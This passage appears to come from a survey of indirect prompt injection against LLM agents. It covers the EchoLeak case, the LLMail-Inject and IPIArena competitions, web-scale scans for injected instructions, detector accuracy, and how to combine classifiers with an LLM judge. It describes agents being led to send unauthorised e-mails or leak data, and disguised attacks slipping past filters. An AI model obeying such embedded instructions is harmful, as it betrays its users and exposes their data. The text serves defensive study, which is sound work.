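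*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and knew of no attack on a customer. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) notes that the attack also had to get past several safeguards after the classifier, including one that removed links from Copilot's answers. The classifier's mistake would have done much less harm if those safeguards had worked.

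### Competitions with and without a detector

Unlike incident reports, public competitions record the number of attempts. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 839 people tried to make a simulated e-mail assistant send an unauthorised message. The participants knew which defences they faced and made 461,640 attempts over two phases. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of attempts got past the defences and made the assistant send the message.

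The organisers later ran the detectors on every attack that had triggered the assistant's e-mail tool, including those that a defence had caught at the time:

| Detector | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier, first version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Microsoft's text classifier, updated | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, a probe, on three models | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% |
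| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

In a separate check on 1,000 Enron e-mails, the text classifier raised no false alarms and the judge flagged 5.0%, so the judge's lead is partly due to a stricter setting. The judge probably also made better use of the messages' wording. Knowing the user's request couldn't help a detector tell one message from another, because the request was fixed at each level of the competition and never authorised the e-mail.

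The competition's results also fit the idea that people turn to disguise when open commands stop working. A language model sorted the prompts that hadn't triggered the tool, using the label "unclear" for attempts such as social engineering. It gave that label to 17% of the sorted prompts in the first phase and 43% in the second, when the defences were stronger and a blocklist stopped people from reusing earlier attacks. Some of the unclear prompts may not have been attacks, however.

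Disguising an instruction seems to make it less likely to work. In the first phase, about 19% of the submissions that a defence detected triggered the e-mail tool, compared with 4% of those that went undetected. Some undetected submissions were probably harmless tests of the defences, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between escaping detection and making the target model act.

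A second competition, IPIArena, ran with the companies' filters switched off, so attackers had no detector to avoid. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the competitors saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

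Language models assigned each attempt about four strategy labels. Roughly 18% of attempts openly told the model to break its rules, and 38% hid the attack in legitimate-looking content. Attempts in each group succeeded 3.4% of the time. The comparison is rough because the groups overlap and an attack embedded in an ordinary e-mail may still contain a blunt command, but it provides no evidence that disguise helps against the target model itself.

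Neither competition counted implied instructions separately. Gray Swan, the company behind IPIArena, ran further rounds until August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new bug bounty on production agents. If those agents keep their usual filters, the results could show more directly which kinds of wording get past them.

### Injections on the open web

The attacks found on public web pages are much cruder. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and added examples from two other search services. They confirmed 15,387 injections, and 99% of these were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

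Most of the injections weren't attempts at theft, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. Some site owners wanted to stop AI systems from reusing their content, and others wanted to expose automated visitors. A site owner arguably has some authority over how others use the site's content, so not all of these texts are attacks in the ordinary sense, even when they ask for something the model's user didn't want.

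Google reached a similar conclusion in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a survey of pages from the same public archive. The survey found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of unsophisticated attempts to steal data. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases.

Both teams began by searching for phrases typical of known injections. Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 phrases, many of which were variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. Such a search is suited to finding direct overrides, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how many implied instructions exist. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed implicit cases and describe their count as a lower limit. The surveys also exclude private mailboxes, where a message like EchoLeak's would arrive.

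Still, the known attacks on the open web are overwhelmingly crude, which is the best case for simple classifiers. Even a list of phrases can find them with few false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues' list matched 20,350 pages in the main crawl, of which 9,676 contained real injections. The other 10,674 were harmless, or about nine per million pages crawled. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged around 12 million harmless pages.

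More than half of the list's alarms were false, many of them triggered by tutorials, documentation and news articles about injections. Google had the same problem and used its Gemini model, then human reviewers, to remove the harmless matches.

### Why the sources disagree

OpenAI describes the attacks that work, whereas the web surveys count the attacks that contain familiar phrases. Both accounts can be right. For example, if an agent's classifier catches 98% of crude attacks and 20% of implied ones, most of the attacks that get past it could be implied even if most of the attacks sent were crude.

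| | Sent | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| Implied | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 941 | 59 |

The classifier's developer could accurately report that it catches 94% of the attacks, even though implied instructions make up 5% of the attacks and 68% of those it misses. An investigator who studied only the misses would wrongly conclude that most attackers use implied instructions. If the target model also resists crude commands better than disguised ones, implied instructions would make up an even larger share of the successful attacks.

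Published vulnerabilities such as EchoLeak are drawn from the attacks that detectors missed, and researchers have more reason to publish a clever bypass than a blocked one. Competitions have a similar bias because they reward whatever beats the defence, and a few skilled people can dominate the results. In IPIArena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. These sources are good evidence that disguised attacks are possible and that determined people find them, but they don't show how often such attacks occur. Implied instructions could also still be common in places or wordings that the web surveys didn't search.

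### A cheap classifier as the first check

A small classifier is worth running if crude attacks are common and the target model sometimes obeys them. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Small models followed them in 4.2% of runs and closed commercial models in 0.6%. A builder therefore gains more from adding a classifier to a small, vulnerable model than to a strong one.

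Sending only flagged text from the filter to a slower judge saves compute, but any implied instruction that the filter misses never reaches the judge. The filter adds very little protection when the judge reads everything. In the LLMail-Inject data, adding Microsoft's text classifier to the judge raised the detection rate only from 99.4% to 99.6%.

A builder can get most of the savings without this gap by running the judge whenever the filter raises an alarm or a proposed action, such as a payment or a message to an outsider, could do serious harm. The second trigger should apply even when the filter has flagged nothing, because passing the filter should never count as permission to act.
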